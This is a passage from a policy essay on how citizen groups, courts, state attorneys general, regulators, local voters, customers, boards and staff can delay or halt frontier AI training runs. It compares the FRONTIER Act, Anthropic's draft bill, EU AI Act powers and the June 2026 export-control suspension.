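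States have more freedom to let outsiders sue. Under California's Proposition 65, anyone can give the authorities 60 days' notice and then sue a business that fails to warn people about toxic chemicals. A state could add the same right to its frontier AI law, which would let groups enforce the law's duties themselves. They would not get the regulator's confidential files or a place in its negotiations unless the legislature added those too.

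### Groups that go soft and groups that go too far

If companies can capture a regulator, they can presumably capture a civil group with a much smaller budget. A developer might fund the group's research, give it early access to models or hire its best staff. A group that values its role in regulation may also become reluctant to risk it by suing. Cohen and Suzor describe activists' fears of "consultation theatre" and of institutions that use up their energy, and suggest that companies may have to pay for the participation of groups that can't afford it. That would create the dependence that a tripartite regulator should avoid.

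Ayres and Braithwaite would make the seat contestable, so that a group that becomes too lenient can lose it to a more determined rival. This works where many groups follow an industry closely. In AI, few civil groups have the necessary expertise, and some of them share funders and former colleagues. A government could pay for the seat through a levy, as with the auditors in Gujarat, and publish the group's other sources of income.

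Contestability can also discourage cooperation, because a group that must compete with rivals for supporters may prefer a public fight to a quiet settlement that would do more good. Other groups may want no frontier AI at all and use each procedure to delay it. That is an honest position, but it makes the cooperative half of tripartism impossible, because a developer gains nothing by making concessions to a group that no concession will satisfy.

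### How much delay lawsuits cause

American environmental law offers the best measurements of this second danger. The National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind the collider case, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and opponents can sue if they think the study is inadequate. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permits, examined 387 such cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between publication of the environmental study and the end of the case. Non-profit groups brought 72 per cent of the cases, and the agencies won about 80 per cent of them.

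The economic cost of those years depends on how much work went ahead during them. The 4.2 years include the time before anyone sued, and many projects can continue while a case is pending unless a judge orders a halt. Cases that end sooner, in a lower court or a settlement, don't appear in the sample. The agencies' high rate of victory also doesn't mean that most of the suits were frivolous, because an agency that expects to be sued may write a better study in the first place. It may also write a longer study than necessary.

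Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University studied projects instead of appeals, which gives a better idea of how common litigation is. Of 355 large energy and transport projects that completed a full environmental study between 2010 and 2018, opponents challenged 28 per cent in court before construction. The rate was 50 per cent for pipelines and nearly two-thirds for solar projects. Solar farms can harm desert wildlife, but few people would call them more dangerous than pipelines, so a right to sue doesn't ensure that people will use it against the worst projects.

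A four-year delay would affect AI far more than a pipeline because it would span several generations of models. A developer forced to wait for a final ruling would have lost its place in the industry by the time it won. If it didn't have to wait, the court would be ruling on a model the developer had already replaced. Musk's case took more than two years to reach a verdict that he had sued too late.

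Separating the right to sue from the power to stop development would reduce both problems. Bringing a claim would not halt anything by itself, and a judge would pause a training run only after a quick hearing on whether the danger looked serious and the claim was likely to succeed. Short deadlines for filing and deciding claims would help, and specialist judges might too. A group that repeatedly brought weak claims could lose its special status but keep the ordinary right to complain. Even a month's pause would be expensive for a developer with a large training run under way, but a court could weigh that cost against the evidence much more easily than the cost of an open-ended delay.

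## Who may order a model stopped

A judge can halt a training run only if a law allows it, and Congress has never passed such a law for AI. In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, which would let the Secretary of Commerce order a stop. Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, which leaked in October, would instead require the Secretary to ask a judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

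The European Commission already has powers over models sold in Europe. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls, which were not designed for that purpose, to take two Anthropic models out of use.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act | Export controls, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Evaluators must alert the Secretary; nobody else has a formal role | The Commerce Department | The scientific panel can send an alert | No known procedure |
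| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington | The European Commission | The Trump administration |
| What they must show | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same scale of harm, how and when it could happen, and that nothing milder would work | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No public explanation |
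| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | 45 days at a time | No fixed limit | 18 days |
| Does it reach training? | Yes | Yes | Doubtful before release | Apparently not |
| Does it reach internal use? | Yes | Yes | Only in limited cases | Apparently not |

### How a FRONTIER order would work

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on the training run that worries the university scientist after a preliminary determination that the run presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but if there was no time, the Secretary could skip this step, with written reasons.

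The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chose, would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. Before it lapsed, the Secretary could replace it with a final order, which would need written findings and last 90 days. Together the two orders could stop a run for 135 days before the Secretary had to make new findings, and the bill sets no limit on renewals.

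An order can cover any or all of development, release and internal use. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model that the developer trains largely on its outputs. This prevents a developer from escaping an order by slightly retraining and renaming the model. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

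A developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would ask whether the decision was reasonable and lawful, not whether she would have made it herself. Before a final order is issued, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it in court on any other grounds. Forty-five days is a long time for a company about to launch a product, though the Secretary couldn't stop the model this way again without materially different facts.

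The bill gives outsiders very little influence over whether a model is stopped. Licensed evaluators who find an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but they assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The scientist could write to the Secretary, but the Secretary wouldn't have to answer, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish reasons for not acting.

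### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft uses the same figures for deaths and damage, but the harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who find such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. Business Today points out that Commerce officials couldn't shut down a model themselves even if they agreed with the evaluators.

The Secretary would have to approve a detailed case and take it to the district court in Washington. According to Wiblin, the government would have to explain specifically how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no less restrictive measure would work. The judge would decide from scratch, without deferring to the department's expertise. Each order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

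Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom Zvi quotes, adds that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm a stop would do to the developer, but not the harm of letting the developer continue. He thinks a court might find it harder to restrict a frontier model under the draft than under existing law.

### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale or withdraw it from the European market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

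The Commission must evaluate a model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can demand safeguards against a systemic risk. Article 93 requires only that a restriction or withdrawal be necessary and appropriate. The harm needn't be imminent, because the act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable effects. The AI Office may discuss the problem with the developer first, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding instead of restricting the model.

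The Commission's power is weaker over development than over sales. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission could therefore remove a finished model from 27 countries while the developer kept using it internally to build the next one. A developer can challenge such a decision in the EU's courts, but a worried scientist probably couldn't, because those courts are strict about hearing anyone whom a decision doesn't affect directly and individually.

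### The June suspension

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of US export controls. The administration lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the government's controls concerned foreign users, and that Anthropic blocked everyone to avoid breaking them. The government didn't directly order Anthropic to disconnect its American customers, but a company with millions of customers can't easily tell which ones are foreign.

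The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained shortly afterwards that the administration had given no public explanation. Outsiders therefore had no stated grounds to dispute, and there was no hearing. A lawsuit would also have been difficult. If the controls rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as such measures usually do, the ordinary rules for reviewing federal decisions didn't apply, and challengers were left mainly with constitutional claims.

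The FRONTIER Act would prevent some suspensions of this kind. It would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other order based on that risk. But an administration could still use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign army. If the administration didn't have to publish its reasons, a court might struggle to tell whether an order was based on catastrophic risk or something else.

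The suspension shows that the executive can take a model off the market very quickly without an AI law. It is poor evidence about whether the executive will stop the right models, because outsiders still can't judge how dangerous these two were.

### Abuse and neglect

Anthropic has particular reasons to fear a Secretary with wide discretion. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February, four months before the suspension, and that Anthropic went to court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. Wiblin, who opposes the draft, accepts that hostile officials could use such a power to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research.

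Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Zvi reproduces. He wrote that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" because the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but that the standard mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and pointed out that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers.

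Zvi replies that these comparisons work against the draft. Under American workplace safety law, the Secretary of Labor can get a temporary order from a judge before the employer has heard about it. He also thinks AI needs a stronger power than workplace safety does, since losing control of an advanced system might be irreversible. He would let the government stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards.

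The workplace law also lets a worker who may be injured ask a court to make the Secretary of Labor seek an order, if the Secretary has arbitrarily failed to do so. A similar right would suit an outside objector, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers include none. Legislators writing one for AI would have to decide who counts as the endangered worker when everyone is in danger, a problem that defeats most suits over shared risks.

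Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, takes a position between Anthropic and its harshest critics. In comments that Zvi quotes, he calls the draft "pretty reasonable" and says someone who takes safety seriously might still weaken the emergency power if they distrusted the executive. But he considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and objects that it wouldn't require auditors to have a government licence. Licensing matters more when a judge has to approve every stop, because if developers choose lenient auditors, the government will have little evidence to bring to court.

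The opposite danger is that the Secretary does nothing, because in both bills a federal stop depends on one political appointee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions about a large Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips. The inquiry hasn't settled the matter. But an official whose family might gain from the growth of AI would be an awkward choice as the only person in the country who could start proceedings to stop a model.

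Judicial review of an order protects the developer from a vindictive Secretary, but it doesn't help when a Secretary never brings a case. Anthropic's draft is much better designed to prevent misuse of the power than failure to use it. The FRONTIER Act makes it easier for a Secretary to act, but it does as little as Anthropic's draft about one who doesn't want to.

### Letting state attorneys general ask

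Wiblin proposes letting state attorneys general also petition the court in Washington. They answer to different voters from the President, and many belong to the other party. Like the rule that two of five objectors must agree, this would separate the right to raise an alarm from the power to stop a project, because the judge would still decide.

Some invented figures show how much this could help. Suppose the Secretary would bring a case in half of all real emergencies, and the judge would grant 80 per cent of justified requests. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would then stop 40 per cent of the dangerous projects. If ten attorneys general could also bring cases, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of doing so in a real emergency, at least one official would bring a case in 98.6 per cent of emergencies, and the court would stop 79 per cent of the dangerous projects.

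The real gain would be smaller, because attorneys general from the same party tend to act together and all of them might rely on the same evaluator. More petitioners also can't raise the figure above 80 per cent, since one court would still decide every case. Developers would have to answer more weak petitions from ambitious politicians, though the judge could dismiss those quickly.

The states would also need information. Anthropic's critics could borrow a useful provision from the FRONTIER Act, which would give attorneys general who opt in access to evaluators' reports, including urgent reports on whether a new problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. These attorneys general could sue a developer for breaking the bill's rules on evaluation, but they couldn't ask for an emergency order, so they might read the warning and then have to wait for the Secretary to act.

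Eight states are already trying to use their existing powers by suing OpenAI. Zvi reports that they want a court to bar further testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. They also want to stop it from creating models that can improve themselves until it can ensure that those models will share human values. No American court has granted anything like this, and a judge would struggle to decide when a company had met the second condition.

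The FRONTIER Act appears to leave room for such suits. Its emergency procedure is the exclusive route only for federal officials, and it preserves general state laws that don't target AI developers. Anthropic's draft is less clear. Wiblin found that it lists the power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk among the powers states would lose. In the leaked text, that clause isn't connected to the part that overrides state law, so it would have no effect as written. He suspects Anthropic meant to connect it. Cimino later said the company would make it clearer that states could regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model, but that is different from letting states order a shutdown.

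### A 10 per cent chance next year

Suppose credible experts think a particular model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe next year, but can't point to any event about to happen. A 10 per cent chance of mass death is far more than people accept from a reactor or an airliner, but nobody can check the forecast in time.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to be present but allows the catastrophe to be months away. A Secretary could therefore argue that a model with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe months from now qualifies, because that chance exists today. The developer would answer that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, judges have decided for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring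 to the agency. But they couldn't review the Secretary's reading until there was a final order, so it would stand for up to 45 days.

Keeping the model stopped for the whole year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. Each renewal would need a new finding that the risk was still imminent. This finding would be harder to defend each time if the estimate had stayed at 10 per cent and nothing had happened.

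Anthropic's draft would probably fail the test. It also uses the words "present or impending", and Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction would clearly qualify. The government would also have to explain when the catastrophe could occur, which the experts in this example can't do. Even if it won, it would need nine consecutive orders to cover the year.

Letting state attorneys general petition wouldn't solve this problem if they had to meet the same standard, because their petitions would fail for the same reason as the Secretary's.

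The European rules, as written, suit the case best, because a foreseeable risk is enough to justify a restriction and the restriction has no expiry date. But it would mainly keep the model from European customers. If the experts were afraid of what the model might do inside the company, the restriction would leave most of the danger in place.

Under export controls, the administration could act on the experts' estimate immediately. As far as the public can tell from what happened in June, it could also act on a weaker estimate, or because it disliked the company.

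Lowering the standard has drawbacks too. Wiblin notes that Dario Amodei puts a 25 per cent chance on AI going "really, really badly", though not within a year. If an expert's estimate were enough on its own, a Secretary could already justify stopping every frontier developer, or only one that the President disliked. A better rule might drop the demand for an imminent event but require the government to show a specific dangerous ability or failed safeguard in the model it wants to stop. The judge could then consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether a later order would still come in time.

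### The fight over preemption

Preemption is when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Technology companies want Congress to preempt state AI laws because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent rules are especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair point about AI laws in general, but it applies much less to frontier safety laws, which put their main duties on companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

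The companies have had little success in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump tried to discourage state laws without Congress. He ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

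An executive order can't repeal a state law, but White House pressure can still help stop a bill from becoming one. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate, although it had a Republican sponsor and had cleared a House committee without dissent.

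The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. It would therefore displace much of what California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require. In return, it would create the emergency power described above and a national duty to undergo assessments. Its definition of a critical safety incident is wider than California's, since losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt.

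Whether this is a good trade depends on how much an objector trusts the federal government to enforce the new law. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) said in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Alex Bores, whom Zvi quotes, argues that the company's October draft fails this test because it is weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state law. Cimino replies that some members of Congress won't support a safety bill without preemption. That may have been true when he wrote it, but the elections soon changed who would be voting.

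On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Lau and colleagues put these at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of work in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She hasn't released the full text, and the changes reported so far don't concern the emergency power.

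The new majorities make broad preemption much less likely, but they can't pass a strong federal law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. If every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House, including at least 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies bipartisan openings on AI but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

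In early December the state laws therefore remained in force, and no federal law had replaced them. Several states may now add to them, since the Democrats also took full control of six more state governments and won five new attorney general offices. If Congress adopts a floor, someone will have to decide which state laws count as more protective, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists as an open question. A state law that required more disclosures would be an easy case, but one that let the state's attorney general ask a local judge to halt a training run would be harder, because the developer could argue that Congress meant to leave that decision to the Secretary of Commerce.

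## Making an objection costly to ignore

Federal officials still lack an emergency power designed for dangerous AI, so objectors mostly have to make going on more expensive for the developer than stopping. A developer moved only by cost gives way when

*p* × *L* > *V*,

where *p* is the chance that a sanction arrives, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *V* is what the developer gains by going on. This is the earlier formula for a credible threat, simplified by assuming that a developer that complies escapes the sanction.

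Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $47 billion faces a fine of 3 per cent of that revenue, or $1.41 billion. If continuing is worth $500 million to the developer, the fine deters it only when the chance of being fined is above about 35 per cent. If continuing is worth $2 billion, the fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be imposed. These figures are illustrative, and outsiders would find the value of continuing especially hard to estimate.

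The test leaves out reputation, conscience and delay. A company may fear losing its customers' trust more than it fears a fine, and its leaders may stop because they think the objector is right. Delay can also cost more than a fine. If a sanction kept this developer's products off the market for a month, the developer would lose about $3.9 billion in sales, nearly three times the fine. So someone who can only delay a company may have more leverage than someone who can fine it.

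### Permits and local votes

Data centres need land, electricity and usually a local permit, which gives residents a way to delay them. The number of groups opposing data centres in the United States rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026).

Estimates of what local opponents have stopped vary widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed from January to March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the same researchers counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter. For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites the research firm Relae's count of 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion. Local governments refused seven and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers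 withdrew the other five.

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter cancellations at about $130 billion, twice Relae's figure. It also finds that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were cancelled. Some of these gaps arise because Data Center Watch includes delays and Heatmap's total doesn't. Only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment, so every dollar total is uncertain.

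Moratoriums on data centers have had much less effect on construction schedules. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked active moratoriums against the records of thousands of projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). It found that more than 300 local moratoriums and a statewide pause in New York would probably delay three projects with 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with the 38 gigawatts it expects to open in 2027. The count excludes a pause on permits in Texas.

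Most moratoriums freeze new applications and leave existing approvals alone. A moratorium can delay a project only if it covers the site, takes effect early enough, and leaves the developer no way around it. Michigan has 45 moratoriums but almost no planned projects for them to delay. Brownsville, Texas, removed the site of a planned SpaceX data centre from its city limits, so its moratorium no longer applies there. By contrast, a Pennsylvania township adopted a pause before the developer NorthPoint had applied for a special exception, and local approval has slipped to next year.

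Heatmap and SemiAnalysis can both be right because they count different things. Heatmap counts money in early proposals, many of which nobody would have built anyway. Analysts quoted in Heatmap's *America's AI Boom Is Coming Apart* (2026) consider only 35 per cent of planned data centres credible. SemiAnalysis counts capacity that is due soon, most of which a council can no longer refuse. If local opposition slows AI development, the effect will appear mainly after 2027.

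On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the measures were milder than bans or halts, although some press reports treated them all that way. The most common approach was to cap electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some measures were pauses of about 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval.

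A few places went much further. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio passed outright bans with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse. More than half of the November measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so residents in those places didn't need a sympathetic council to get a vote.

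But most of these residents were not objecting to frontier AI as such. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* lists their most common worries as the environment, costs and living near a huge facility. A developer can address all of these without changing its models. In a September 2026 poll of 2,610 registered voters by the advocacy group GoodPower, a binding promise to protect local electricity rates raised support for a data centre by up to 14 points. Such a promise would probably cost a developer much less than abandoning a training run.

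### If construction moves elsewhere

Leverage over power and land is also blunt. A 25-megawatt cap applies equally to a data centre that trains frontier models and one that stores hospital records. A developer refused in one county can try the next. Archie Hall of The Economist, quoted in Tom's Hardware, guesses that moratoriums affect where companies build more than whether they build. Even the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide sympathetic to restrictions, accepts that developers may turn to neighbouring states with weaker rules.

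Some critics fear that the work will move to China. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States hosts about 74.5 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of large groups of AI chips) and China 14.1 per cent. Delaying a few gigawatts of computing capacity would barely change that ratio, though a long national moratorium might.

Supporters can reply that there are now fewer places to move to. Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, and those states hold 41 per cent of planned American data-centre capacity, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. Moving abroad is also risky. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are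 Unraveling* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

The likely delay is still small. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that developers will add 121 gigawatts between 2027 and 2030. Texas lifted its permit pause on 17 November, but governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new one. Rystad estimates that if such pauses lasted an extra year, the country would have 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, about 4 per cent less. Most of the missing capacity would arrive by the end of 2030.

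Rystad Energy expects new financial terms to have a more lasting effect. From January, Virginia will require large electricity users to sign 14-year contracts and post up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Similar rules already cover states with more than half of planned capacity, so they are harder to avoid by moving. But they burden speculative projects most, and a rich developer with firm plans can pay.

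The critics are therefore largely right about any single training run, because a developer can usually do it in an existing data centre. Over several years, though, local leverage can make expansion slower and more expensive. Objectors who care about AI safety could also use that leverage to bargain. For example, a state that controls access to its grid might offer a developer a connection in return for earlier notice of large training runs, if state and federal law allowed it.

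### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Customers can punish a developer by taking their business elsewhere. The most expensive recent case involved a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on AI.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

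Anthropic refused to give way. It says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A company in litigation has reason to give a high estimate of its losses, but even a fraction of that sum would exceed the value of the contract. Anthropic may have expected to win in court, or feared losing the trust of staff and other customers if it yielded. Its leaders may also have meant what they said about weapons and surveillance. The *p* × *L* test doesn't distinguish between these motives, and it would have predicted Anthropic's decision poorly.

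The courts have split on the government's two designations. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California held that one was unlawful retaliation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

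Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

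Few customers have anything like this power. A hospital that dislikes a developer's training plans can cancel its subscription, but it can't forbid its suppliers to use the developer's models. Customers who want more caution would have to act together and want caution more than the best model.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman had more formal authority over a frontier developer than any outsider has had. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent removed him as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board clearly had the legal power to do this, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission, so it didn't have to put investors first.

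OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, but the company depended on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft backed Altman and offered to hire anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI, according to MIT Technology Review's *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Within five days of the firing, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

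The threat worked even against directors who didn't care about profit. If the staff had left, they would have continued the same research at Microsoft, where the board had no authority. The board could have wrecked OpenAI by holding out, without slowing the research.

Three critics of the industry conclude in an MIT Technology Review opinion piece that those with the money make the rules. Money certainly mattered, but so did the board's failure to explain itself. Employees who had seen convincing evidence against Altman might have been slower to sign.

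A similar reversal happened at the chipmaker Nvidia in 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, and the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the following days. On 17 November the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia's board and OpenAI's both gave way in under two weeks, although only Nvidia's had to answer to shareholders.

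### Staff and insurers

Employees have also used their leverage to make a company more cautious. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was small relative to Google's revenue, so *V* was low, while the protesters were expensive to replace. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, which suggests the protest's effect wore off as the company's interests and the political climate changed.

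A developer can cope with one resignation much more easily than with a mass departure. A researcher who resigns alone may have more influence by explaining why, unless a confidentiality agreement forbids it.

Insurers could apply pressure more quietly, by charging a careless developer more or refusing to cover it. Lenders and large customers often require insurance, so a refusal could delay a deal. But insurers may leave the market. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time.

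An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the developer or its customers, which gives them some reason to be careful. It gives them much less reason to worry about a catastrophe that would cost more than everything the developer owns, because a bankrupt developer can't pay for the rest of the damage.

### Voters and polls

Mother Jones cites an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns on the November measures by about 100 to 1. Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, backing Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favoured AI. Voters still restricted data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. The group's estimate may be too high, but the results show that the industry can outspend its opponents and still lose when people see a direct effect on their town or bills.

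In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the result can't separate voters who fear superintelligence from voters whose electricity bills have gone up. It also doesn't show which way the issue moved their votes.

Polls differ on how many people oppose local data centres. An August survey published by Heatmap found that 75 per cent of the public opposed data centres in their communities. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Ohio adults were opposed in Ohio Northern University's October poll. It also cites a Pew survey in which six in ten adults said they would not be comfortable with a new data centre in their area. These figures don't show a trend, because discomfort is milder than opposition and Ohio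 may differ from the country as a whole.

A question about speed is more relevant to someone objecting to frontier development. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Because respondents had to weigh rules against speed, their answers are more informative than simple support for "safety". But Gallup didn't ask whether anyone should stop a training run, and respondents may have been thinking mainly of their personal data.

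So far Congress has moved faster on electricity than on frontier models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect people whose electricity bills rise because of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed, but it hasn't passed either chamber. Michigan voters have, however, elected William Lawrence to the House after he campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause on AI development, so opposition to data centres can bring critics of AI development into office.

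### Three public appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that year. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter.

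The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support for it. Developers again carried on, but less than a year later Bloomington's council and the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill were proposing legal bans on superintelligence. The statement may have helped make that demand respectable, but showing that it did would require evidence from the sponsors, who might have reached the same position anyway after the year's hacking incidents.

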